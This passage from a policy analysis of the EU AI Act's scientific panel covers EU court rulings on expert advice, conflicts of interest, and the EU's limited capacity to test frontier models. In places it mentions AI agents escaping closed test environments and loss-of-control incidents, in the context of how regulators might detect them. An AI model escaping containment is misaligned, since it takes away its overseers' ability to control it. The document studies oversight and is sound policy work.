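The regulation that withdrew virginiamycin's authorisation also withdrew that of bacitracin zinc, another antibiotic used in feed. The manufacturer of bacitracin zinc sued too. The legislation allowed the EU institutions to withdraw an additive's authorisation without an opinion from the responsible scientific committee. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance held that, where the facts were particularly complex, the institutions could do this only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.

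This could be awkward for the Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative and has no express duty to consult the panel first. A designated company could argue that the panel exists partly to advise on classification, that judging a model's capabilities is about as complex as judging an antibiotic, and that the Commission needs an exceptional reason to act without the panel's advice.

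The company's argument is serious enough that the Commission should ask the panel before designating a model. The Commission could fairly reply that it has its own technical staff and can draw on the Joint Research Centre, and that the ruling came from a field with its own legislation and a strong emphasis on human health. But asking the panel might delay a designation by a few weeks, which would do the Commission far less harm than losing in court.

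The Alpharma judgment bears on a designation in three other ways:

- In an administrative procedure against a specific person, the authority must hear that person even if no rule provides for it. Alpharma could not use this right, because the measure was general legislation. A designation concerns one provider's model, so the provider could probably rely on it.
- Judges assess a decision on the information that the institution had, or should have had, when it took the decision. A designation would not become unlawful because new tests a year later gave different results. By the same logic, the Commission could not rescue a poorly supported designation with evidence it found afterwards.
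- If an institution has published guidelines on how it will use its discretion, judges check whether its decision is consistent with them. The Commission would therefore have trouble designating a protein-design model such as ESM3 while its guidelines on general-purpose models still pointed the other way. It would do better to revise them first.

### How much proof a warning needs

Both antibiotic cases depended on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. The Court of First Instance held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, and did not have to wait for anybody to fall ill. But they could not adopt a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on conjecture. The scientific data available at the time had to provide adequate evidence of the risk.

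That middle position is a sensible way to read the AI Act's phrase "concrete identifiable risk". A repeatable test in which a named model broke into a realistic computer network would support an alert, even if nobody had used the model for a real attack. Unreplicated results from a single laboratory would be harder to judge, rather like the Dutch resistance genes. They might justify asking the company for information but be too weak for a designation.

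The principle may not apply to every risk from AI. The judges derived it from the EU treaty's provisions on the environment and extended it to measures protecting human health. Their reasoning would easily cover a model that helps people make pathogens, but applying the principle to a model that manipulates voters would require a new argument.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's Pfizer judgment, scientists also estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, while the institutions decide how much risk society should accept. The institutions consider factors such as whether the harm would be reversible. The panel could follow this division by estimating, for example, that a safeguard fails in 2% of attempts and describing what an attacker could then do, leaving the Commission to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

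Paskalev thinks that a rigid division can keep precaution out of decisions. Scientists usually avoid asserting an effect until they have good evidence for it, so their conclusions may leave out harms that are merely possible, and officials may then act only on those conclusions. His example, taken from the legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher, is the Southwood Working Party, which made an early assessment of the cattle disease BSE. The group stated that it was in uncharted waters, that the disease was not then known to be transferable to humans, and that more research was necessary.

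His solution is to let people draw two conclusions from the same evidence, one about what is known and another about what to do in the meantime. This would suit the AI panel, whose alerts need only a "reason to suspect". Members could vote for an alert while doubting that the danger was real, as long as they thought the evidence justified an investigation.

### A member with a conflict of interest

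Two cases about medicines concern the experts themselves. In 2018 the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a drug made by the Spanish company PharmaMar, after a negative opinion from EMA's medicines committee. According to the Court of Justice's judgment, the General Court annulled the refusal in 2020, and Germany and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's assessment. It found that the General Court had wrongly treated experts from a university hospital as if they worked for a pharmaceutical company (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the assessment*, 2023).

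EMA's policy on competing interests in principle rules out people employed in the pharmaceutical industry. The hospital had a small unit that made medicines, and that unit might have counted as a pharmaceutical company. According to Baker McKenzie's *Medicines for human use* (2023), the Court held that this did not automatically make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company.

The ruling suggests that judges would hesitate to exclude from the AI panel every professor whose university had released a model. The comparison is inexact because the Court was interpreting a term in EMA's own policy, while the AI Act itself defines "provider", and that definition could cover a whole university even if only a small laboratory was responsible for the model.

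The dispute continued after the 2023 ruling, and European Biotechnology Magazine's *EMA-Gate* later reported that PharmaMar had won its case against EMA. The 2023 ruling is therefore better evidence of how to treat university hospitals than of whether the Aplidin procedure was fair.

The second case, D and A Pharma, is more worrying for the panel. The Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a drug because an expert on EMA's medicines committee had a conflict of interest. According to Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024), one member's conflict is enough to compromise the committee's objective impartiality, even if the conflict arises only from overlapping functions and the member has behaved properly.

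LexisNexis says that under this approach, a consultancy for a drug company or a leading role in a clinical trial can compromise an expert's impartiality when the expert assesses a potential rival to that company's product. It adds that the company challenging the decision does not have to prove bias, which is usually very hard.

AI companies compete closely, so many of the panel members' industry ties could raise this problem. Suppose a member who used to advise company A votes for an alert about company B's model, and B complains. B's complaint might succeed even if the alert passed by 34 votes and would have had a majority without that member, because the Court was concerned with the impartiality of the procedure rather than the vote count.

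A large panel is more likely than a small one to include a member with an overlooked conflict of interest. If each member independently had a 2% chance of such a conflict in a particular case (an invented figure), the chance of at least one among three members would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Among all 60 members it would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. Members' declarations would often reveal real conflicts, but a quick check before each vote makes more sense than relying on forms filled in months earlier. The check should cover both the company concerned and its main rivals.

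Overlapping roles could cause trouble even without ties to industry. Alessandro Abate is both a panel member and the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. If he voted for an alert and then advised the Office on how to respond, a company might object that he had helped both to raise the suspicion and to judge it. Nothing suggests that he has done this, and he could avoid the problem by standing aside from one of the two roles. A company could make the same objection after the AI Office decides to act. The Secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise on the measures, and the Implementing Regulation does not stop it from choosing the people who wrote the alert.

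### Whether a faulty alert would undo a designation

A company would probably have to challenge the designation rather than the alert, because an alert alone does not change its legal duties. It could then argue that a fault in the alert had carried over into the Commission's decision. Pfizer made a similar argument after Denmark took emergency action without sending its complete scientific file. It claimed that this made the later EU measure unlawful.

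The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument. Once the Commission had started its own procedure, it had to assess the risk independently of the Danish authorities. The judges were reviewing only the EU's assessment, so a fault in the Danish one would not have made the EU measure illegal.

In D and A Pharma, by contrast, a conflicted expert had taken part in the assessment behind the decision. A faulty alert could resemble either case, depending on how it was used. If the AI Office treated the alert as a tip, obtained the company's documents and ran its own tests, the company would find it hard to blame the result on the alert. If the Commission copied the alert's benchmark table into its decision, any conflict of interest among the experts who wrote the alert would be a problem for the decision too.

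This gives the AI Office a legal reason to do its own work even when an alert looks convincing. It also means members need not perfect an alert before sending it. They should, however, make sure that nobody with a conflict of interest takes part, because the Commission can repeat a weak test far more easily than it can show that a conflicted member had no influence.

### Reasons that bind their authors

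Experts can also lose authority by changing the reasons for their advice. Paskalev describes a dispute over a genetically modified potato that a company wanted to grow in Europe. The potato raised concerns about resistance to two antibiotics, kanamycin and neomycin. EFSA argued in its favour that the crop was very unlikely to pass resistance on to people and that the antibiotics were not important in human or veterinary medicine.

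The World Health Organization then published a report that identified the antibiotics as very important. In Paskalev's account, the assessment had treated both points as necessary, so losing one should have led EFSA to reconsider. Instead, EFSA kept its opinion and presented either point as enough on its own. He thinks this damaged EFSA's credibility. When he wrote in 2012, five member states were challenging the authorisation in court.

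An AI alert could have the same problem. Suppose the panel warns about a model because it can find unknown software flaws and because users can easily get around its safeguards. Two weeks later, the company repairs the safeguards. If the alert did not make clear whether the first finding was worrying enough on its own, anything the panel said next would look like a change of position. Members could avoid this by stating in the alert which findings they consider sufficient on their own and what new evidence would change their minds. The AI Office would also know what to check.

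### The panel's dependence on the Commission

The AI panel is closer to SCAN than to EMA's committee, because SCAN was also an advisory committee of the European Commission. The Commission's Implementing Regulation gives the AI Office a larger role in the process than the institutions had in either older case.

| | SCAN in the antibiotic cases | EMA's medicines committee | The AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
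| Where it belongs | The Commission | EMA, a separate agency | The Commission, where the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run its Secretariat |
| What starts its work | A question from the Commission | A company's application to sell a drug | A request through the AI Office, or the members' own decision |
| Who decides afterwards | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The Commission | The AI Office on alerts, the Commission on designations |
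| Whether a decision needs its opinion | Yes, except in exceptional circumstances | The Commission based its refusal of Aplidin on one | The Act does not require one |
| Duty to explain a departure from its advice | Yes, at the scientific level of the opinion | The reasoning in Pfizer's case should apply | No express duty when the AI Office closes an alert |
| Independence | Opinions had to be independent | EMA's policy in principle rules out industry employees | No job or contract with a provider that could affect independence |

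The AI Office helps run the panel, receives its alerts and decides what to do about them. The Commission, which includes the Office, also selects the members, appoints the chair and the rapporteurs, pays for requested work and decides whose terms to renew. Members can start an alert themselves, but almost everything else before and after the vote depends on the Commission, which the alert is meant to prompt to act.

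This matters most when an alert embarrasses the AI Office. If the panel warns that an unclassified model has matched the leading ones for six months, it is also saying that the Office missed it for that long. The officials who decide whether to close the alert then have an interest in finding it unconvincing. They may well be fair, but outsiders can't tell unless the Office publishes its reasons.

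The two-year term could also discourage criticism. All 60 appointments end at the same time in 2028, and the regulation does not require the Commission to explain why it renews one member and not another, so a researcher who wants a second term has some reason to stay on good terms with the AI Office. There is no evidence that anybody has withheld criticism for this reason, and a professor with a secure job may not care much about renewal.

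There are good arguments for keeping the panel close to the Commission. In Pfizer's case, the judges had no doubt that SCAN's opinion met the standards of excellence, transparency and independence, although SCAN worked at the Commission's request and under its responsibility. EU law therefore does not seem to require a separate agency. Because the panel and the AI Office worked closely together, the Office was also able to use members' questions about the loss-of-control incidents within four weeks. Finally, elected politicians should be able to hold somebody responsible for the final decision, which is easier if a commissioner makes it than if a professor does.

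Both disputes over impartiality arose from EMA's medicines committee, even though EMA is a separate agency. Moving the panel out of the Commission would protect it from pressure by the AI Office but would not address members' ties to companies.

A modest change would be to have the Joint Research Centre run the Secretariat alone when the panel is working on an alert. The Centre is also part of the Commission, but it does not decide whether to investigate a provider. Its staff could check for conflicts of interest, help members write the alert and send it to the AI Office, whose officials would see it only after the vote. The Implementing Regulation, not the Act, requires both departments to run the Secretariat, so the Commission could probably make this change without new legislation from Parliament.

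### Where the comparison fails

Advanced AI models have no settled equivalent of a toxicity test or a clinical trial. In the Pfizer judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union describes scientific risk assessment in four steps, and each is harder for a model:

- Identifying the hazard means finding out what harm the model could do, and testers may miss an ability that appears only with certain tools or instructions.
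- Characterising the hazard means working out how the harm varies with its cause. Scientists can vary the dose of an antibiotic. A model has no agreed dose, because its performance depends on the number of attempts, the tools and the user's skill.
- Assessing exposure means establishing who comes into contact with the hazard, which nobody can do fully for a model that anyone can download.
- Characterising the risk means combining the earlier results into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, which is only as good as the three steps before it.

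The difference is one of degree. Virginiamycin had been used on farms for three decades, yet SCAN and the Council still drew opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence. Better methods would give the AI panel stronger evidence for an alert, but would not end disputes about how to respond to one.

The other large difference is that a company must get authorisation before it can sell a medicine, which gives it a strong reason to provide the experts with data. If the experts remain unconvinced, the drug stays off the market. An AI provider can release a model without the panel's approval. If the panel lacks data, the model stays on sale, and panel members or the AI Office have to find a reason for concern.

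Procedural mistakes therefore have different consequences for drugs and AI models. When judges annul a refusal to authorise a drug, the drug does not immediately go on sale, and the authorities can assess it again. If they annulled an AI model's designation as a systemic risk, the model would remain available, and its provider would no longer have the extra duties on risk and security unless the model was already in the systemic-risk class for another reason. A strict rule on experts with conflicts of interest mainly protects the company in both cases, but with AI the public may bear more of the consequences when the Commission gets the procedure wrong.

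Court cases are also slow compared with AI development. Pfizer waited nearly four years for a judgment after the Council withdrew virginiamycin, and the Court of Justice ruled on Aplidin almost five years after the Commission's refusal. A provider that challenged a designation in 2027 might get a final ruling in 2031 or 2032. By then it would probably have replaced the model several times. The terms of the panel members who voted for the alert would have ended in 2028 unless the Commission renewed them.

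## Whether the panel gives the EU its own technical capacity

An authority has its own technical capacity if it can find out whether a company's claims about a model are true without taking the company's word for it. For an advanced AI model, it needs:

- people who know how to test such models;
- enough of those people's working time;
- access to the model, before release as well as after;
- computing power and test tools;
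- a secure way to handle secrets such as model weights;
- the authority to demand access and to act on the results.

The panel clearly has the people needed for technical capacity, but little else that is needed. The Commission can supply some of what is missing by appointing panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### Asking a question and testing the answer

Suppose a company claims that its new agent breaks out of a closed test environment in fewer than one run in a thousand. A panel member who knows the field could write good questions in an afternoon, such as how many runs the company did, which tools the agent had, and whether the company counted attempts that its safeguards stopped.

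Testing the claim takes much more work. Even if the agent never escaped, a tester would need about 3,000 runs to be 95% confident that the true escape rate was below one in a thousand, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At an assumed 2 million tokens per run and $10 per million tokens, the runs would cost $60,000. If software flagged 5% of the runs for a person to read, at half an hour each, the reading would take 75 hours, about two working weeks. Someone would first have to build a test environment that the agent could not damage or leave.

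Panel members contributed some of the questions in the AI Office's November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows that the panel can help the Office question companies. There is no public record of members testing a model for the Commission.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a company's safety claims depend on decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the decisions visible without dictating them. Panel members could use it to question a company closely, even if they had only its documents.

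But documents can only show what the company tested. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters in Dublin in October that AI companies were not investing enough time and resources in testing their models, according to The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. If she is right, some necessary tests were never run, and the EU would have to run them itself or make the companies do it.

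### How much time the members have

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires panel members to "dedicate the necessary effort" to their tasks and to keep to the timelines in the rules of procedure, but it sets no minimum or maximum number of days of work. Most members have academic jobs, so they work on the panel part-time.

The estimates below assume that a full-time employee works 215 days a year and that each member spends six days a year in meetings, roughly the pace of the panel's first six months.

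| Days per member per year | Total for 60 members | Full-time equivalent | Full-time equivalent without meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 days | 2.8 people | 1.1 people |
| 20 | 1,200 days | 5.6 people | 3.9 people |
| 40 | 2,400 days | 11.2 people | 9.5 people |

Twenty days seems a reasonable guess for a researcher with other duties. On that assumption, the panel's work outside meetings equals that of about four full-time employees. The AI Office unit that supervises the most advanced models has around 36 staff, who together work about 7,740 days a year. To match that, each of the panel's 60 members would have to give it 129 days a year.

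The number of days its experts work understates the panel's value, because a specialist may see in an hour that a test is worthless, while a capable generalist might take weeks to notice or never notice. That expertise helps most when the panel gives advice. Running an evaluation requires people who are available for several weeks in a row, often at short notice, so ten professors with two free days a month each cannot easily replace one full-time tester.

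### How members can test a model for the Commission

The strongest route from advice to testing is Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), referred to here as the evaluations regulation. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026. Under the two texts, an evaluation by panel members would go roughly like this:

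1. The AI Office establishes that it has a ground to evaluate the model, which is either a question about compliance that documents cannot settle or a systemic risk from a model already in the class.
2. The Office consults the Board.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards before it requests access.
4. The Commission appoints the members. It can do this directly, whereas it has to find other experts through a public call, a standing list drawn from one, or a procedure under the EU's financial rules.
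5. The Commission sends the provider a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. It can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model has to respond.
6. The members run their tests. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it.

According to the European Commission, the access can extend beyond the interface that customers use to source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Testers can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the tests. Otherwise, the company could see the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

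#### The conflict check

Article 7(4) of the Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to consider whether appointing a panel member as an evaluator could affect the member's ability to do a current panel task independently, impartially and objectively. If it could, the Commission reassigns the panel task to somebody else.

For example, a rapporteur might be writing an opinion on how to test models for hacking skills when the Commission appoints her to evaluate one company's model. She would then know that company's secrets and might, without meaning to, recommend tests that suited its model. The Commission would probably replace her as rapporteur.

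The Article 7(4) check protects a member's current panel tasks from being affected by the evaluation, but it does not cover whether earlier panel work might bias the evaluation. A member who had finished drafting an alert about a model could therefore pass the check and go on to evaluate that model, though the provider would surely object.

The evaluations regulation has its own independence test, which may catch some such cases. The Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with others, the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert. The regulation does not mention authorship of an alert, so the Commission would have to address it under the general impartiality requirement.

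Contracts with providers are a factor but do not automatically exclude an expert. The test is still likely to be hardest to pass for members from organisations that evaluate models commercially, who may have the most practice in evaluating models.

#### Secrets and computing power

Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must also assess whether the person has, or has access to, proper information security protocols. A member from a specialised laboratory may already have them, but a law professor with a university laptop probably does not. A computer science department may not be much better protected against a foreign intelligence service seeking a model's weights. Working on the Commission's or the provider's premises would be safest, but it takes more of members' time.

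The panel as a whole would learn little from such an evaluation, because the members involved have to keep what they see confidential. The test results would belong to the Commission.

Neither regulation gives the panel computers or a testing budget. If members test a model through the provider's interface, the provider's machines do most of the computing, and the Commission can require the provider to supply enough capacity for the test. The article on access does not specify who pays. If the Commission obtained the weights, it would need suitable hardware of its own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to hold its weights.

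#### Before release

Article 92 does not set up a routine check of models before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Europe has no such check, while the American one is voluntary and explicitly includes no power to clear a model in advance. It is unclear whether the Commission could use Article 92 on an unreleased model, because how far the Act covers testing and development is disputed.

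The evaluations regulation contains one power that could stop a release. Where there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including keeping a model off the market. But the Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. For an unreleased model, that would normally require evidence from inside the company. A provider might also argue that the Commission cannot create such a strong power in a procedural regulation.

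### Access to Mythos and Astra

The EU's experience with two American models in 2026 shows how hard getting access can be. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, in April and gave a preview version to a small group of organisations. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company without getting access, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

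OpenAI was more forthcoming and offered the EU its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* lists the AI Office among the recipients. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the Office's enforcement powers began in August.

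Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two still had to agree on how to keep the model secure on the European side, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American government also had to approve. It had at first opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments, according to CNBC reporting summarised in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*.

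On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received that version three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine reported that by September Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

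The EU probably never tested the earlier Mythos Preview. CEPS's mid-June commentary *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared Mythos. This most likely refers to the offer, since the talks on secure access came afterwards and Regnier confirmed only Mythos 5, in September.

ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models by 10 September, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to roll out a week earlier. AFP does not report when ENISA received Astra. If the agency had it before the release, that was because OpenAI chose to share it.

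ENISA's tests are useful, but their value for enforcement is limited. The agency specialises in cybersecurity, so its work is unlikely to show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen or manipulate voters. None of the reports on the September agreement mentions access for panel members. The AI Office might share ENISA's results with them, but the panel's rules don't require it to.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that a voluntary arrangement reached after five months sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its legal powers. A company that gives access voluntarily can choose the version, the date and the conditions. From 2 August the Commission could have demanded these under Article 92, if it had grounds. It may have seen no reason to start a legal dispute when the talks were nearly finished.

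A formal demand might not have worked much faster. If the US government forbids a company to share a model and the EU threatens to fine it for refusing, the company has to break one side's rules or withdraw the model from Europe, and the panel members' expertise does not help resolve that conflict.

### The EU's other technical resources

The AI Office has few staff to evaluate advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, puts the number at 37 and says the unit is one of six in the Office. According to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, the whole Office employs about 145 people, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that around 35 of them supervise the most powerful models. The counts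 are similar, but none separates engineers from lawyers and policy officers, so the number who can run a technical evaluation is probably lower.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but they may not all test advanced models. The number equals the 53 posts the Commission wanted for its Digital Omnibus tasks minus the 15 it planned to fill with existing staff. If these are the same posts, many of the new people will supervise finished products such as chatbots.

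Recruitment has been slow, partly because the Commission pays fixed salaries and cannot match what AI companies pay, Dagens PS reports. The frontier unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in EU telecoms policy but had not worked directly on AI safety, according to tportal.

The panel helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. A researcher who would never take a Commission job may agree to a few weeks' work a year, but Touzet thinks supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030 in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech technology site. If each member worked 20 days a year, the panel would close only about 3% of the gap between 36 and 160 staff,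 excluding time spent in meetings.

The Joint Research Centre adds scientists beyond the AI Office's own staff. But it serves the whole Commission, and the panel's rules do not reserve any of the centre's staff or computers for testing AI models.

Contractors may provide more testing capacity than the panel. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety. Five lots covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harms. A sixth was for software to evaluate agents. At an assumed €150,000 a year for each specialist, €9 million would pay for 60 person-years of work. At 20 days per member, the panel would provide about 12 person-years outside meetings over three years.

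The lots match four of the five areas in which the panel began planning its work in November 2026, and the agent software fits the fifth, evaluations. It would be sensible for contractors to build and run the tests while panel members check whether the tests measure the right thing. Members from different fields could also help the AI Office avoid following the news too closely. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control.

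### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute is the obvious comparison because its main job is the kind of testing that the EU finds difficult. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the entire frontier unit in Brussels had a year later.

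| | European Union | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 36 in the frontier unit in 2026, plus 60 part-time panel members and contractors | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Money | About €9 million in contracts tendered in 2025, besides staff costs | £100 million in initial funding, announced in 2023 |
| Mythos Preview | No confirmed test | Tested it while access was still restricted |
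| Legal power | Can demand access and fine a company | Is not a regulator and relies on companies' agreement |

The sums are not directly comparable, because the British figure was meant to cover a whole organisation and the European one covers only outside contracts. The difference in results is clearer. According to CEPS, the institute found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. The EU had no test results of its own for a model that might threaten European hospitals and power grids, and had to rely on Anthropic and the British.

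The comparison also shows that legal power and technical capacity can develop separately. The UK got access without the power to compel it, probably in part because companies valued the institute's tests. Companies may be less willing to show a problem to the AI Office, which can fine them for it. The EU can demand access when a company stops cooperating, but it first needs people who know what access to demand and how to use it.

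Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe would work with Canada, the UK and others on model evaluation, verification and AI security, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). This cooperation could be the quickest way to get test results, and panel members could judge how reliable they were. But the EU would still depend on other governments' access and priorities. A company might also refuse to let the British institute share results that the Commission could use in a case against it.

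### How well equipped the EU is

Virkkunen has described the EU as well equipped to deal with AI risks and has cited the panel's 60 experts. Good evidence supports part of this claim. The Commission has the legal power to demand access to models, including their weights and employee-level tools, and can fine a company for refusing. It recruited people who build evaluations for a living, and they provided useful questions within weeks of their first special meeting. Few governments have both binding powers and so many outside specialists to call on.

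According to ECO, however, she admitted in November that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This is evidence against the EU's early warning system, but weaker evidence of poor testing skills. Even a regulator with 200 engineers might have missed an escape that the company had also missed. But more engineers could have tested whether the released models were prone to such behaviour and examined the companies' monitoring.

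In a letter before the EU leaders' first joint discussion of AI, held in Dublin in November, Estonia and Finland called on Europe to "establish EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents", according to Arab News. An incident response team needs people on call, a way to share information between countries and a clear idea of who is in charge. The panel provides none of these, and the Act did not create it to do so. The letter suggests that two technically advanced member states did not think the existing arrangements were enough, but it doesn't show that the panel has failed.

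Both positions can be partly right because they concern different abilities. The EU is quite well equipped to ask good questions, in large part because of the panel. Its ability to test the answers is much weaker and depends mainly on the AI Office's staff, its contractors and access to the models. The panel's 60 experts are evidence of the first ability, but they are little evidence of the second until the Commission appoints some of them to carry out tests.

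### Getting more testing out of the panel

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. These teams would see problems earlier than anyone in Brussels could, but they would need dozens of full-time specialists, whom the EU is already struggling to hire. People who work alongside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to criticise them.

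A cheaper first step would be to have a few members do most of the panel's testing. If five members agreed to work half-time for a year, they would provide nearly 540 days, almost as many as the whole panel would at ten days each. They could work in longer stretches and prepare tests before the next major release. The Commission could complete the security checks in advance and pay the members' universities to release them from teaching.

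Under Article 7(4), these five might have to give up some panel tasks, which the other 55 could take over. They should probably also abstain from voting on alerts about any model they might evaluate. This would make 31 votes slightly harder to reach, but the Commission would have a small team that could start testing within days of getting access.
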